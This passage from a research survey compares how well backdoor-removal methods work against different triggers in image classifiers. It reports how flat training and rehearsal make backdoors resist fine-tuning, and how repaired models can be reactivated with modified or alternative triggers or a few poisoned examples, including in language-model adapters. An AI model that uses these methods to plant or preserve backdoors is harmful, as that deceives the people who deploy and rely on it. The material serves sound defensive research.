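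Recovery accuracy can also mislead in such cases. The repaired BadNets model classified 38.6% of triggered pictures correctly, compared with 42.0% of clean ones, so adding the patch made it only slightly worse. For Input-aware, the figures were 69.9% and 89.6%, a gap of almost 20 points. Fine-tuning therefore left a far better classifier in the Input-aware case, but the trigger still had a large effect on it. To tell general damage from a surviving backdoor, an experimenter needs to compare recovery accuracy with clean accuracy after the repair as well as before it.

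## How much of the difference is due to the trigger itself

The attacks compared so far differ in more than their triggers. In WaNet and input-aware attacks, the attacker runs the training, while in BadNets and Blended the attacker only alters the data. Researchers also chose different poisoning rates, networks, settings and amounts of clean data. Any of these differences could explain why a removal method succeeds against one attack and fails against another. Some experiments help to separate these explanations by changing only the trigger, or by keeping the trigger fixed and changing something else.

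### Attacker access

Among published attacks, trigger design is correlated with the access the attacker needs. Of the 20 attacks in the 2024 edition of BackdoorBench by Wu and colleagues, six use input-specific triggers, and all but SSBA of those six require control of training. Eleven of the other 14 need only altered data.

*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) kept the triggers and changed the training. The attacker looks for weights in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The attacker then simulates the defender's fine-tuning on clean images, penalizing changes to the weights that matter most to the backdoored model. The table shows attack success rates for the same BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 10%.

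| Attacker's training | Ordinary fine-tuning | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Flat region only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 99.99% |
| Rehearsal only | 40.5% | 80.0% | 6.1% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each change to the training defeated different removal methods. Flat training defeated FT-SAM, which works by finding nearby weights where the model fits clean pictures badly. Flat training probably leaves few such weights within reach. Rehearsal protected the backdoor mainly from ordinary fine-tuning and NAD.

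Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison on traffic signs with four triggers. FT-SAM left attack success rates between 0.06% and 7.1% after ordinary training, but 100% for all four triggers after flat training and rehearsal. An attacker who controls training can therefore make the choice of trigger almost irrelevant to these methods. The flat Blended models in the D3 experiments and the channel limit from Grond had similar effects.

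Controlling training doesn't make a backdoor harder to remove unless the attacker uses that control for this purpose. Nguyen and Tran used it to hide WaNet and Input-aware from detection, and both backdoors are usually easy to remove. That control doesn't seem to be why Input-aware is easy to remove, though. Pham and colleagues used input-specific triggers from a ready-made generator to poison data for ordinary training, and on traffic signs this backdoor was the easiest of the four to remove. SSBA, another input-specific data-poisoning attack, is among the hardest, so neither the attacker's level of access nor input-specificity is enough to predict how easily a backdoor can be removed.

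### Poisoning rate

Wu and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10. Before any defence, a higher rate usually made the attack more successful. After defence with fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse, the attack success rate typically rose at first as the poisoning rate increased, then fell sharply at higher rates.

Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to how well the model fits the defender's pictures. They examined LC, a clean-label attack that places patches on pictures of the target class. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored model classified 99% of the defender's pictures correctly before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had little to correct and barely changed the neurons' activations. At 10%, the model classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the activations much more.

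This is convincing for LC, but LC is a special case. As with SIG, poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 leaves no clean airplane images to train on, which alone could explain the drop to 92%.

Fine-tuning removed the Input-aware attack at 10% but not at 5%. A lack of clean airplane pictures cannot explain this difference, because the attack takes its pictures from every class. Min and colleagues' alternative explanation, based on overlapping features, did not fit their Blended results well, so the cause of the pattern is less well established than the pattern itself.

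ANP and i-BAU worked fairly well at all five poisoning rates, except against a few attacks. Wu and colleagues suggest that a high rate makes a backdoor more pronounced and so easier for these methods to find. Against SIG, ANP pruned 328 neurons at 5% and 466 at 10%. CLP did worse as the rate rose, perhaps because more neurons then carried the backdoor and pruning them all would have damaged the model.

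By contrast, Dunnett and colleagues found that changing the poisoning rate between 1%, 5% and 10% made little difference to most of the eight leading methods. The exception was FT-SAM, whose attack success rates changed considerably at lower poisoning rates. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Abad and colleagues, the average attack success rate after i-BAU was 24.6% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 26.2% at 20%. After NAD, it was 32.0% at the lower poisoning rate and 25.0% at the higher one.

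These findings are compatible because both groups pooled results over several attacks and networks, which can hide large changes for one attack, such as Input-aware. Dunnett and colleagues also left ordinary fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning out of this part of their analysis, although Wu and colleagues had found a strong effect on both.

### The defender's clean pictures

Dunnett and colleagues gave defenders 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. For fine-tuning methods, fewer images mainly meant more damage to the repaired model. Clean accuracy and recovery fell considerably further with FT-SAM, PBE and NAD, while SAU was less affected. Dunnett and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since these methods can change millions of weights to fit a few images.

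Most pruning methods were less sensitive to having fewer images. BNP and ANP kept their clean accuracy and recovery, although ANP left higher attack success rates. NPD removed backdoors about as well as before but lost more clean accuracy. How fine-tuning and pruning methods rank against each other therefore depends on the defender's data as well as on the trigger.

Defenders given 100 images per class also had a much larger share of the training set on Tiny ImageNet (20,000 images, or 20%) than on CIFAR-10 (1,000 images, or 2%). They still tended to get worse results on Tiny ImageNet.

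The source of the clean pictures may matter as much as their number. Wu and colleagues took the defender's pictures from the training set, which probably explains how a model could classify 99% of them correctly when its accuracy on new pictures would be closer to 93%. Pham and colleagues set aside 5% of the training set for the defender before training. Their ordinary BadNets model classified 91.5% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, so it should have misclassified about 210 of the defender's 2,500 pictures, compared with 25 at 99% accuracy.

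Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in response to its mistakes, and the model should make more mistakes on unfamiliar pictures, so a defender who has such pictures should find it easier to change the weights. This could be one reason why Pham and colleagues reduced BadNets' attack success rate to 3.0% at a poisoning rate of 1%, whereas Min and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning left it at 99.8%. But the attack also started weaker in Pham and colleagues' test, at 75.1%, and the training settings differed. Fine-tuning two copies of the same backdoored model, one on familiar pictures and the other on an equal number of unfamiliar ones, would test the explanation directly.

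D3's success with artificially generated pictures is weak evidence either way, because D3 relies less on such mistakes to move the weights.

### The network

Some networks barely learn certain backdoors. Tajalli and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. BadNets reached an attack success rate of 100% and Blended 99.0%, but WaNet reached only 22.1% and BppAttack 3.5%. On a ResNet-18, all four attacks succeeded at least 98.5% of the time.

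The BppAttack result is close to what a clean model would produce. The transformer misclassified about 21% of clean pictures, and if these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2.3% of triggered pictures would be assigned to the target class by accident. For WaNet, even a perfect defence could not score a DER above 0.61. Both backdoors would seem easy to remove from this network if only the attack success rate after removal were measured, because neither worked properly before removal.

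Transformers in general may not have this problem. The small transformer's clean accuracy was only 80.6%, compared with 94.7% for the ResNet-18. On the larger, pretrained transformer that Wu and colleagues used, even the input-aware attack worked well. How well a network learns the ordinary task could matter as much as the network's design.

Wu and colleagues also found that the convolutional network VGG-19 generally learned SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack less well than two convolutional networks that have residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. To look for a cause, they showed each network equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures. For every neuron, they selected the pictures that activated it most and calculated what share carried the trigger. The highest share in a layer shows how closely the neuron most responsive to the trigger follows it. On VGG-19,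 this share was sometimes low even in the last layers. Residual connections may strengthen the trigger's signal as it passes through the network, but comparing three networks cannot establish this.

The network also affects removal, even when every attack works before the defense is applied. The table shows attack success rates after FT-SAM in Pham and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments, which used ordinary training and a 10% poisoning rate. Before FT-SAM, all nine backdoors succeeded at least 99.8% of the time.

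| Trigger | ResNet-18 | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2% | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Blended | 7.1% | 85.9% | 21.3% |
| SIG | 1.3% | 40.5% | 64.2% |

FT-SAM removed the patch-triggered backdoor from every network, but its results for Blended's overlay and SIG's stripes depended heavily on the network. Blended was the hardest to remove from both ResNets, and SIG was the hardest on VGG-16.

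Dunnett and colleagues saw similar shifts for other methods. ANP and NPD left higher attack success rates on MobileNet, and CLP reduced clean accuracy more on EfficientNet. SAU's results varied least between networks.

### CLIP and object detectors

Experiments on other kinds of model can show whether differences between triggers extend beyond ordinary classifiers. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text descriptions. A provider can adapt CLIP to a new task by leaving its main networks unchanged and training only a small added network, which adjusts the class descriptions to each picture. Jindal and colleagues planted backdoors in this added network with four triggers. The attacker controlled the training in all four cases, so different levels of access to training cannot explain any differences in the results.

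For each class, CLIP-Inspector searches for one faint change that makes the model assign all pictures to that class, with no pixel value changing by more than 4 on a scale of 255. The search uses 1,000 unlabelled pictures of things outside the model's classes. If the defender also has some labelled pictures from the task, they can repair the model by adding the recovered change to those pictures and fine-tuning on them with their correct labels.

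The table shows attack success rates averaged over ten datasets and the number of backdoored models, out of ten, for which each search identified the target class. Pixel Backdoor is an older search that tries to change as few pixels as possible. SIBA uses a sparse, faint trigger, and BadCLIP uses a faint pattern optimised together with the model.

| Trigger | Attack success before repair | After repair | Target found by CLIP-Inspector | By Pixel Backdoor | By Neural Cleanse |
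|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 99.7% | 7.6% | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| WaNet | 93.0% | 5.3% | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| SIBA | 66.3% | 5.8% | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| BadCLIP | 98.5% | 7.6% | 9 | 6 | 1 |

With the same attacker access, trigger design made little difference to the repair, but the older search for reconstructing triggers, Pixel Backdoor, still depended strongly on it. After repair, all four triggers were almost equally weak, and average clean accuracy had fallen by no more than half a percentage point for any of them. Pixel Backdoor found every Blended target but only two of the ten WaNet targets.

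The equal repair results may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. In these CLIP models, every backdoor sits in the same small network, so the defender always repairs the same part, whereas in a ResNet-18, different triggers can rely on different layers and channels. The results also come from a single repair method. Comparing it with fine-tuning on clean images alone would show how much the recovered change contributed.

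In object detection, backdoors can also differ in the attacker's goal. A detector draws boxes around objects and labels them, so a backdoor can make it mislabel an object or miss it altogether. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, adapted adversarial unlearning to this task. Because a defender who searches only for changes that cause a wrong label could miss a backdoor that makes objects disappear, they search for changes that cause either outcome, favouring whichever is easier to produce. They focus the repair on the predictions for the affected object, because the many other predictions in the picture would otherwise dilute the correction. In their tests, this method balanced backdoor removal and correct detection better than methods taken from image classification.

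The attacker's level of access also matters in object detection. The same paper describes earlier findings that data-poisoning attacks on object detectors worked much less well than their designers had reported. Often the detector output a box with the attacker's class but kept a second box with the correct class. Attacks meant to hide objects were unreliable even when the attacker poisoned a very large share of the data. An attack that also changed the training loss reliably achieved both misclassification and hiding.

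### Settings and chance

The three large benchmarks mostly used the defences' default settings, which Abad and colleagues consider the only fair choice. A real defender would also struggle to tune a method, partly because, as Dunnett and colleagues point out, setting aside images for tuning would use up scarce clean data.

Some settings matter more for one trigger than another. Wu and colleagues found that NAD weakens Blended only if it pulls the model strongly towards its teacher, but too strong a pull greatly reduces clean accuracy. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned the same traffic-sign models at two learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. The next table gives the attack success rates for ResNet-18 models with ordinary training. "Generated" means triggers from the ready-made generator.

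| Trigger | No defence | Learning rate 0.005 | Learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.99% | 93.31% | 3.09% |
| Blended | 99.97% | 52.74% | 1.86% |
| SIG | 99.99% | 2.86% | 0.14% |
| Generated | 99.98% | 0.15% | 0.02% |

Doubling the learning rate almost eliminated the BadNets backdoor and lowered clean accuracy only from 97.3% to 97.2%. A defender who measured only clean accuracy could not have told which learning rate was better at removing the backdoor.

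Settings that work on one dataset may also fail on another. Abad and colleagues measured this by calculating how far each defence's attack success rate on a dataset was from its average over all datasets. If the attack success rates after a defence were 10%, 40% and 70% on three datasets, the average would be 40% and the mean distance 20 points. Only i-BAU, PDB and Trap and Replace had a mean distance close to zero, but they were still unreliable on ImageNet-1K, where i-BAU and Trap and Replace reduced clean accuracy to nearly zero and PDB did not finish running.

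A moderate gap between two triggers in a single run may also be due to chance, because results varied widely across Abad and colleagues' ten repeated BadNets runs. Those runs used a poisoning rate of only 0.5%, and chance probably matters less at higher rates. When Wu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which pictures to poison, the choice affected the attack at a rate of 1% but made little difference at 10%. Most comparisons of triggers use 5% or 10%, so their results may vary less than those of the repeated runs, but few researchers have checked.

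### The differences that remain

Within each column of the learning-rate table, only the trigger differs, while the network, data, poisoning rate and training procedure stay the same. At the lower learning rate, attack success ranged from 0.15% for the generated triggers to 93.31% for BadNets. At the higher one, it was at or below 3.1% for every trigger. For these models, fine-tuning could remove the backdoor whichever trigger was used, but the trigger determined how high the learning rate had to be.

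The trigger can still matter when the attacker has trained the model to resist fine-tuning. Pham and colleagues applied FT-SAM to models produced by flat training and rehearsal on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, which left attack success rates of 86.3% for BadNets, 88.3% for SIG and 46.8% for Blended. Blended was the easiest of the three to weaken, although on traffic signs, after ordinary training, it had been much harder to weaken than BadNets. A trigger can therefore have a large effect on removal without being consistently easy or hard to remove.

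The difference in trigger reconstruction is less likely to reverse when the poisoning rate, network or settings change, because no fixed mask and pattern can represent WaNet's warp. This difference comes from the trigger design, but it matters less for removal, since a defender can repair a WaNet model without reconstructing the warp.

The best-controlled evidence on removal in general comes from the 2024 benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues. The type of attack, the dataset and the amount of clean data had the largest effects of all the conditions they varied. Five of their attacks (BadNets, Blended, LF, SIG and SSBA) need only altered data, so attacker access cannot explain differences among them. Blended and SSBA were still the hardest to remove. Each attack was tested in 36 scenarios, so a few lucky training runs are unlikely to have produced this result.

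Labels cannot explain the difference among four of the five attacks either, because all of them except SIG change the labels of the poisoned examples. The remaining possible explanations are the trigger's pattern and its strength. Dunnett and colleagues used each trigger at a single default strength, and Wu and colleagues' experiments with patch size showed that strength can matter a great deal. A fainter overlay or a smaller patch might have changed the order of the attacks.

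## What remains in a model after the backdoor appears to be gone

A low attack success rate after a repair shows that the attacker's original trigger no longer works, but a slightly different trigger might still work, or a little more training might bring the backdoor back. Similarly, clean accuracy averaged over all classes can stay high even if the repair has seriously damaged accuracy on one of them.

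Suppose the network in the running example classifies an image as "airplane" whenever certain channels add more than 10 points to that class's score. The white square used to add 15 points, and a repair cuts this to 8. The attack success rate falls to about zero, but a slightly stronger trigger or a small change to the weights could push the contribution above 10 again. In a model that never had a backdoor, the square would add almost nothing.

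### Dormant backdoors

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured how much of a backdoor survives inside a repaired model. They selected the neurons with a high trigger-activated change in the backdoored model and recorded their activations on triggered pictures. They then calculated how similar the activations of the repaired model and of a clean model were to these. For each layer, the backdoor existence coefficient is

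(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean),

where S is the similarity to the backdoored model, and the final score is the average over all layers. A clean model scores 0 and an unrepaired one scores 1. If the repaired model has a similarity of 0.8 and the clean model 0.3, the coefficient is 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71.

The coefficient often stayed high even when the attack success rate was close to zero. It was especially high for FST, probably because FST replaces the last layer, which disconnects the backdoor's neurons but leaves them active. It was lower for i-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU, which train the model to withstand harmful changes.

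Zhu, Liang and Wu then searched for one small change to the trigger that would make it work again on all pictures. They did this for an attacker who can read the repaired model's weights and for one who can only submit pictures and see the scores. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over i-BAU, FT-SAM, SAU and FST.

| Attack | Original trigger | Modified trigger, weights known | Modified trigger, queries only |
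|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.2% | 95.8% | 46.6% |
| Blended | 11.1% | 99.3% | 82.3% |
| LF | 6.6% | 96.3% | 47.3% |
| SSBA | 2.4% | 92.0% | 57.8% |
| WaNet | 0.7% | 95.6% | 74.3% |
| Input-aware | 0.6% | 73.5% | 41.7% |

A small change can also mislead a model that never had a backdoor, so these rates need to be compared with those for clean models. Over all attacks and defences on this dataset and network, the search with known weights succeeded on 93.9% of pictures for repaired models and 85.0% for clean ones. With queries only, the figures were 59.9% and 57.0%. Most of the effect on CIFAR-10 may therefore be unrelated to the backdoor. The evidence that some of the backdoor remains is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the search succeeded on 71.0% of pictures for repaired models and 39.8% for clean ones with known weights, and 40.8% and 14.0% with queries only.

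A defender could try to disrupt the search by adding random noise to every query. In Zhu, Liang and Wu's test, noise strong enough to lower clean accuracy to about 70% or less still left attack success rates between 57% and 75%.

### Relearning from a handful of pictures

A second test measures how quickly a repaired model relearns the backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, briefly retrained repaired CIFAR-10 models and a clean model on 1,000 pictures, of which at most ten carried the trigger and the target label. They included "exact purification" as a best case, in which the defender knows the real trigger and trains the model on triggered pictures with their correct labels.

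The table shows attack success rates after retraining for a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%. Before retraining, every rate was below 6%. PAM is Min and colleagues' own remedy.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered pictures used | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Clean model | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| ANP | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| i-BAU | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
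| FT-SAM | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
| Exact purification | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| PAM | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% |

This is stronger evidence than the search for a modified trigger because it includes a clean model for comparison. Training on five patched pictures did not create a backdoor in the clean model, but it fully restored the BadNets backdoor after each of the five existing repairs. The rates cannot be used to rank the attacks, because the number of triggered pictures differs between columns. Recovery also depends on the network, since on a ResNet-50 the BadNets success rate returned to only 17.9% after i-BAU and 66.9% after FT-SAM.

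Relearning is less of a practical threat than it appears from these numbers, because an attacker who can slip triggered pictures into later training could also plant a new backdoor in a clean model. Min and colleagues kept the number of triggered pictures small because ten BadNets pictures would already have raised the clean model's attack success rate considerably. With the old backdoor, the attacker therefore needs only a few fewer pictures, and the test is mainly useful for measuring what the repair left behind.

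Min and colleagues also designed small changes to the input that mimic the effect of retraining, so an attacker would not need to alter the weights. These changes raised attack success on repaired models by 66 points on average. They had little effect on clean models, partly because the researchers penalised changes that also worked on an exactly purified model.

#### Moving further from the backdoored weights

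To explain the difference between exact purification and the other repairs, Min and colleagues interpolated linearly between each repaired model and the backdoored one. At the halfway point, attack success had risen above 20% for the existing repairs but stayed at or below 2% for exact purification. They concluded that most repairs leave the model too close to the backdoored one.

Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), trains on clean pictures and on pictures with a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. It minimises the average of

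ℓ(f(x; W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖), y),

where W₀ stands for the backdoored weights and W for the current ones. At each step, the defender moves a distance ρ back towards the backdoored model, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update W. The backdoor is stronger at that point, so the gradient still pushes against it when the model at W already seems repaired. FT-SAM also borrows its gradient from a nearby point, but does not aim for the backdoored weights.

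PAM lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet. Min and colleagues used a larger ρ for BadNets and LC than for Blended and SSBA, although a defender in practice would not know which attack to expect. They suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level.

#### Later tests and replies

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the retraining test on ANP, BTI-DBF and SAU in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. In most cases the attack success rate rose above 80%. SAU had been one of the most reliable methods when tested only with the original trigger.

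They also argue that PAM is limited by its dependence on the trigger that BTI-DBF reconstructs. BTI-DBF has difficulty with attacks that entangle the features of the backdoor and the ordinary task, so PAM should work less well against them. Their own method, BI-BAU, is based on the argument that a network forgets an old task most completely when it learns a new one that uses the same features. The changes made to a picture for unlearning should therefore closely resemble the backdoor's features and leave the picture's main content intact. In their tests, the attack success rate after BI-BAU stayed low even when they tried to reactivate the backdoor. No other group has yet confirmed this result.

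Researchers have seen the same pattern in language and vision-language models. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested repaired adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a language model. One pass over five poisoned examples raised their attack success rate from 0% to 100%, while the base model and a harmless adapter stayed at 0%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate after Fine-Pruning or CLP. The backdoor came back considerably more slowly after OrthoPurify, the paper's own method, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses.

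### Alternative triggers

An alternative trigger looks different from the attacker's trigger but activates the same backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, explain why such triggers should exist by looking at the features just before the last layer. They average these features over clean pictures and over the same pictures with the trigger, and define the backdoor direction as

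d = (μ_triggered − μ_clean) / ‖μ_triggered − μ_clean‖.

The last layer gives this direction, d, a large weight in the target class's score. If the weight is 2 and the trigger moves the features 5 units along d, the score rises by 10. Any other change to the picture that moves the features equally far along d has the same effect. In a BadNets model, Abad, Franch and colleagues moved the features of clean pictures along d without using a patch. A shift six-tenths the size of the trigger's usual one raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to 90%.

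Many different triggers can produce the same shift in a model's features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which a ResNet-18 reduces to 512 features. The network is roughly linear for small changes to the image, so at least 3,072 − 512 = 2,560 independent changes leave the features almost unchanged. Adding any of these changes to a trigger alters its appearance with little effect on how it works.

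After a defender trains a model to unlearn one reconstructed trigger, other triggers may still work, depending on which layers change. If the last layer stops responding to d, every trigger that relies on this direction fails. But if the earlier layers instead stop responding to one patch, a different pattern can still move the features along d. Wang and colleagues encountered a simple version of this problem when a patch worked in nine positions and one round of Neural Cleanse disabled it in only one.

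Abad, Franch and colleagues searched for a separate alternative trigger for each image after repairing CIFAR-10 models with BAN and NAD. Their NAD teacher was a model trained entirely on clean data, which most defenders don't have.

| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
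| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

They also fine-tuned models on pictures that had the attacker's original trigger but were correctly labeled. This almost completely stopped that trigger from working, except in some Input-aware models, but alternative triggers often still worked. Unlearning the alternative triggers was even less effective. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the triggers used for unlearning still succeeded at least 95% of the time for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. For Input-aware, the rate was 17.8% on the ResNet-18 and 75.8% on a VGG-19.

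It is less clear whether these patterns use the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues did not report the same search on clean models, which matters because Zhu, Liang and Wu measured an 85% success rate on clean CIFAR-10 models. A search that tailors the change to each picture should mislead a clean model even more easily. In an unrepaired WaNet model, the alternative triggers succeeded 100% of the time, while the attacker's warp succeeded only 60.3% of the time, so some of the alternatives probably exploited ordinary weaknesses. The search favours the backdoor direction, but a standard search without this preference had similar success and also ended up fairly well aligned with that direction.

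Exact purification in the relearning test is nearly the same procedure as unlearning the real trigger, and it left models almost as hard to retrain with the backdoor as a clean model. Either it removes the response to the original trigger but leaves other ways to activate the backdoor, or the alternative triggers that still work afterward are mostly ordinary adversarial changes. Running the relearning test and the alternative-trigger test on the same repaired and clean models could show which explanation is correct.

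Abad, Franch and colleagues conclude that a defender can detect a backdoor by finding any pattern that activates it, but the search must aim at the right class. When they searched for changes that caused any mistake, the target class was among those the model chose least often. This conflicts with the PBE experiments, in which such changes tended to push pictures into the target class, and it weakens a common assumption behind adversarial unlearning.

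### Damage to single classes

A repair can also harm the model on ordinary pictures without much effect on average accuracy. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, compared the accuracy of each class before and after repair and defined the loss for class c as

D_c = max(0, accuracy before − accuracy after).

With 100 equally common classes, a 25-point drop in one class's accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only a quarter of a point, and gains in other classes can offset even that. In one CIFAR-100 model with an Input-aware backdoor, D3 cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised clean accuracy by 0.72 points on average over three runs, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points in each run.

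For each method, Song and colleagues tried several settings, discarded those that left an attack success rate above 10%, and kept the one with the highest clean accuracy. The losses therefore come from models that score well on the usual measures. The next table shows the CIFAR-100 results for a ResNet-18, in percentage points. Fine-tuning and NAD have no Input-aware results because none of their settings met the 10% limit.

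| Method | BadNets: overall change | Worst class loss | WaNet: overall change | Worst class loss | Input-aware: overall change | Worst class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.6 | 13.7 | +2.0 | 9.0 | – | – |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.6 | 16.0 | −1.1 | 15.7 | +5.2 | 9.7 |
| NAD | −9.0 | 30.3 | −3.1 | 19.0 | – | – |
| ANP | −1.9 | 52.0 | +2.2 | 16.7 | +0.2 | 11.3 |
| i-BAU | −4.6 | 29.0 | −1.5 | 24.5 | −0.7 | 29.5 |
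| D3 | −7.7 | 29.7 | −7.1 | 25.7 | +0.7 | 25.0 |

The worst-affected class lost an average of 32 points for BadNets, 21 for WaNet and 19 for Input-aware across the four removal methods with results for every attack. The BadNets average is higher mostly because of ANP, which lowered one class by 52 points. Without ANP, the averages are 25, 22 and 21. On traffic signs, the four-method averages were about 16 points for both BadNets and Input-aware and 11 for WaNet. The choice of removal method therefore seems to matter at least as much as the trigger.

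The worst-affected of 100 classes would probably lose a few points of accuracy after any further training, especially as CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Giving a clean model the same further training would show how much of the loss comes from removing a backdoor.

In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the target class was never the worst affected, even though a repair discourages the model from choosing it. Different methods also tended to damage different classes in the same model. With ANP on CIFAR-100, however, the target class lost the most in every run for BadNets and WaNet. ANP may have removed channels that both the backdoor and real members of the target class relied on.

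Song and colleagues cite earlier work by Hsieh and colleagues, who noticed damage to the target class and added a step to restore it. Such a step would not have helped the Input-aware models on CIFAR-100, where the target was never among the most affected fifth of classes. Defenders can check accuracy class by class, but 5% of CIFAR-100 gives them only about 25 pictures per class. A 25-point drop in a class's accuracy would show up as about six more mistakes, and only if the defender had not used those pictures in the repair.

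### Are the easiest backdoors also removed most thoroughly?

WaNet and Input-aware had the lowest attack success rates after repair in many earlier comparisons, but not in Song and colleagues' experiments. They ran six repair methods three times on each of three datasets, making 54 repair attempts per attack. The attack success rate fell to 10% or below in all 54 attempts for BadNets, 46 for WaNet and 34 for Input-aware.

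Results with a modified trigger suggest that WaNet's removal may be shallow even where it looks easy. After repair, the original warp succeeded 0.7% of the time, but a modified warp found using only queries to the model succeeded 74.3% of the time, far more often than a modified BadNets trigger. This fits the idea that WaNet's noise mode gives the backdoor a narrow boundary. A repair that shifts this boundary slightly would stop the original warp, but a slightly different warp could cross it again. The comparison is only suggestive because Zhu, Liang and Wu did not report clean-model results for each attack.

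The results for Input-aware are mixed. It was the hardest backdoor to reactivate with a modified trigger when the attacker knew the weights, mainly because the success rate was only 21.8% after i-BAU. After the other three repairs in that table, the rate was between 85% and 96%. Small alternative triggers were also hard to find in unrepaired Input-aware models. At the smallest size tested on CIFAR-10, a standard search succeeded 22% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the other three attacks. Training on mismatched triggers may make the network ignore most patterns, including many that an attacker might try later. After NAD, however, alternative triggers worked better on the Input-aware model than on any of the others.

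Min and colleagues tested PAM only on data-poisoning attacks, so its success in the relearning test does not show whether a repair can thoroughly remove WaNet or Input-aware. Both backdoors are at least easy to locate. Of the six attacks that Iwahana and colleagues tested using feature shifts, Input-aware and WaNet made the target class stand out most on all three datasets. On traffic signs, the target's shift was 4.7 standard deviations below the average for Input-aware, 3.9 for WaNet and 2.8 for BadNets. A prominent backdoor is easier for the defender to target with unlearning, but ordinary fine-tuning may disrupt it just enough to stop the original trigger from working while leaving much of the backdoor in place.
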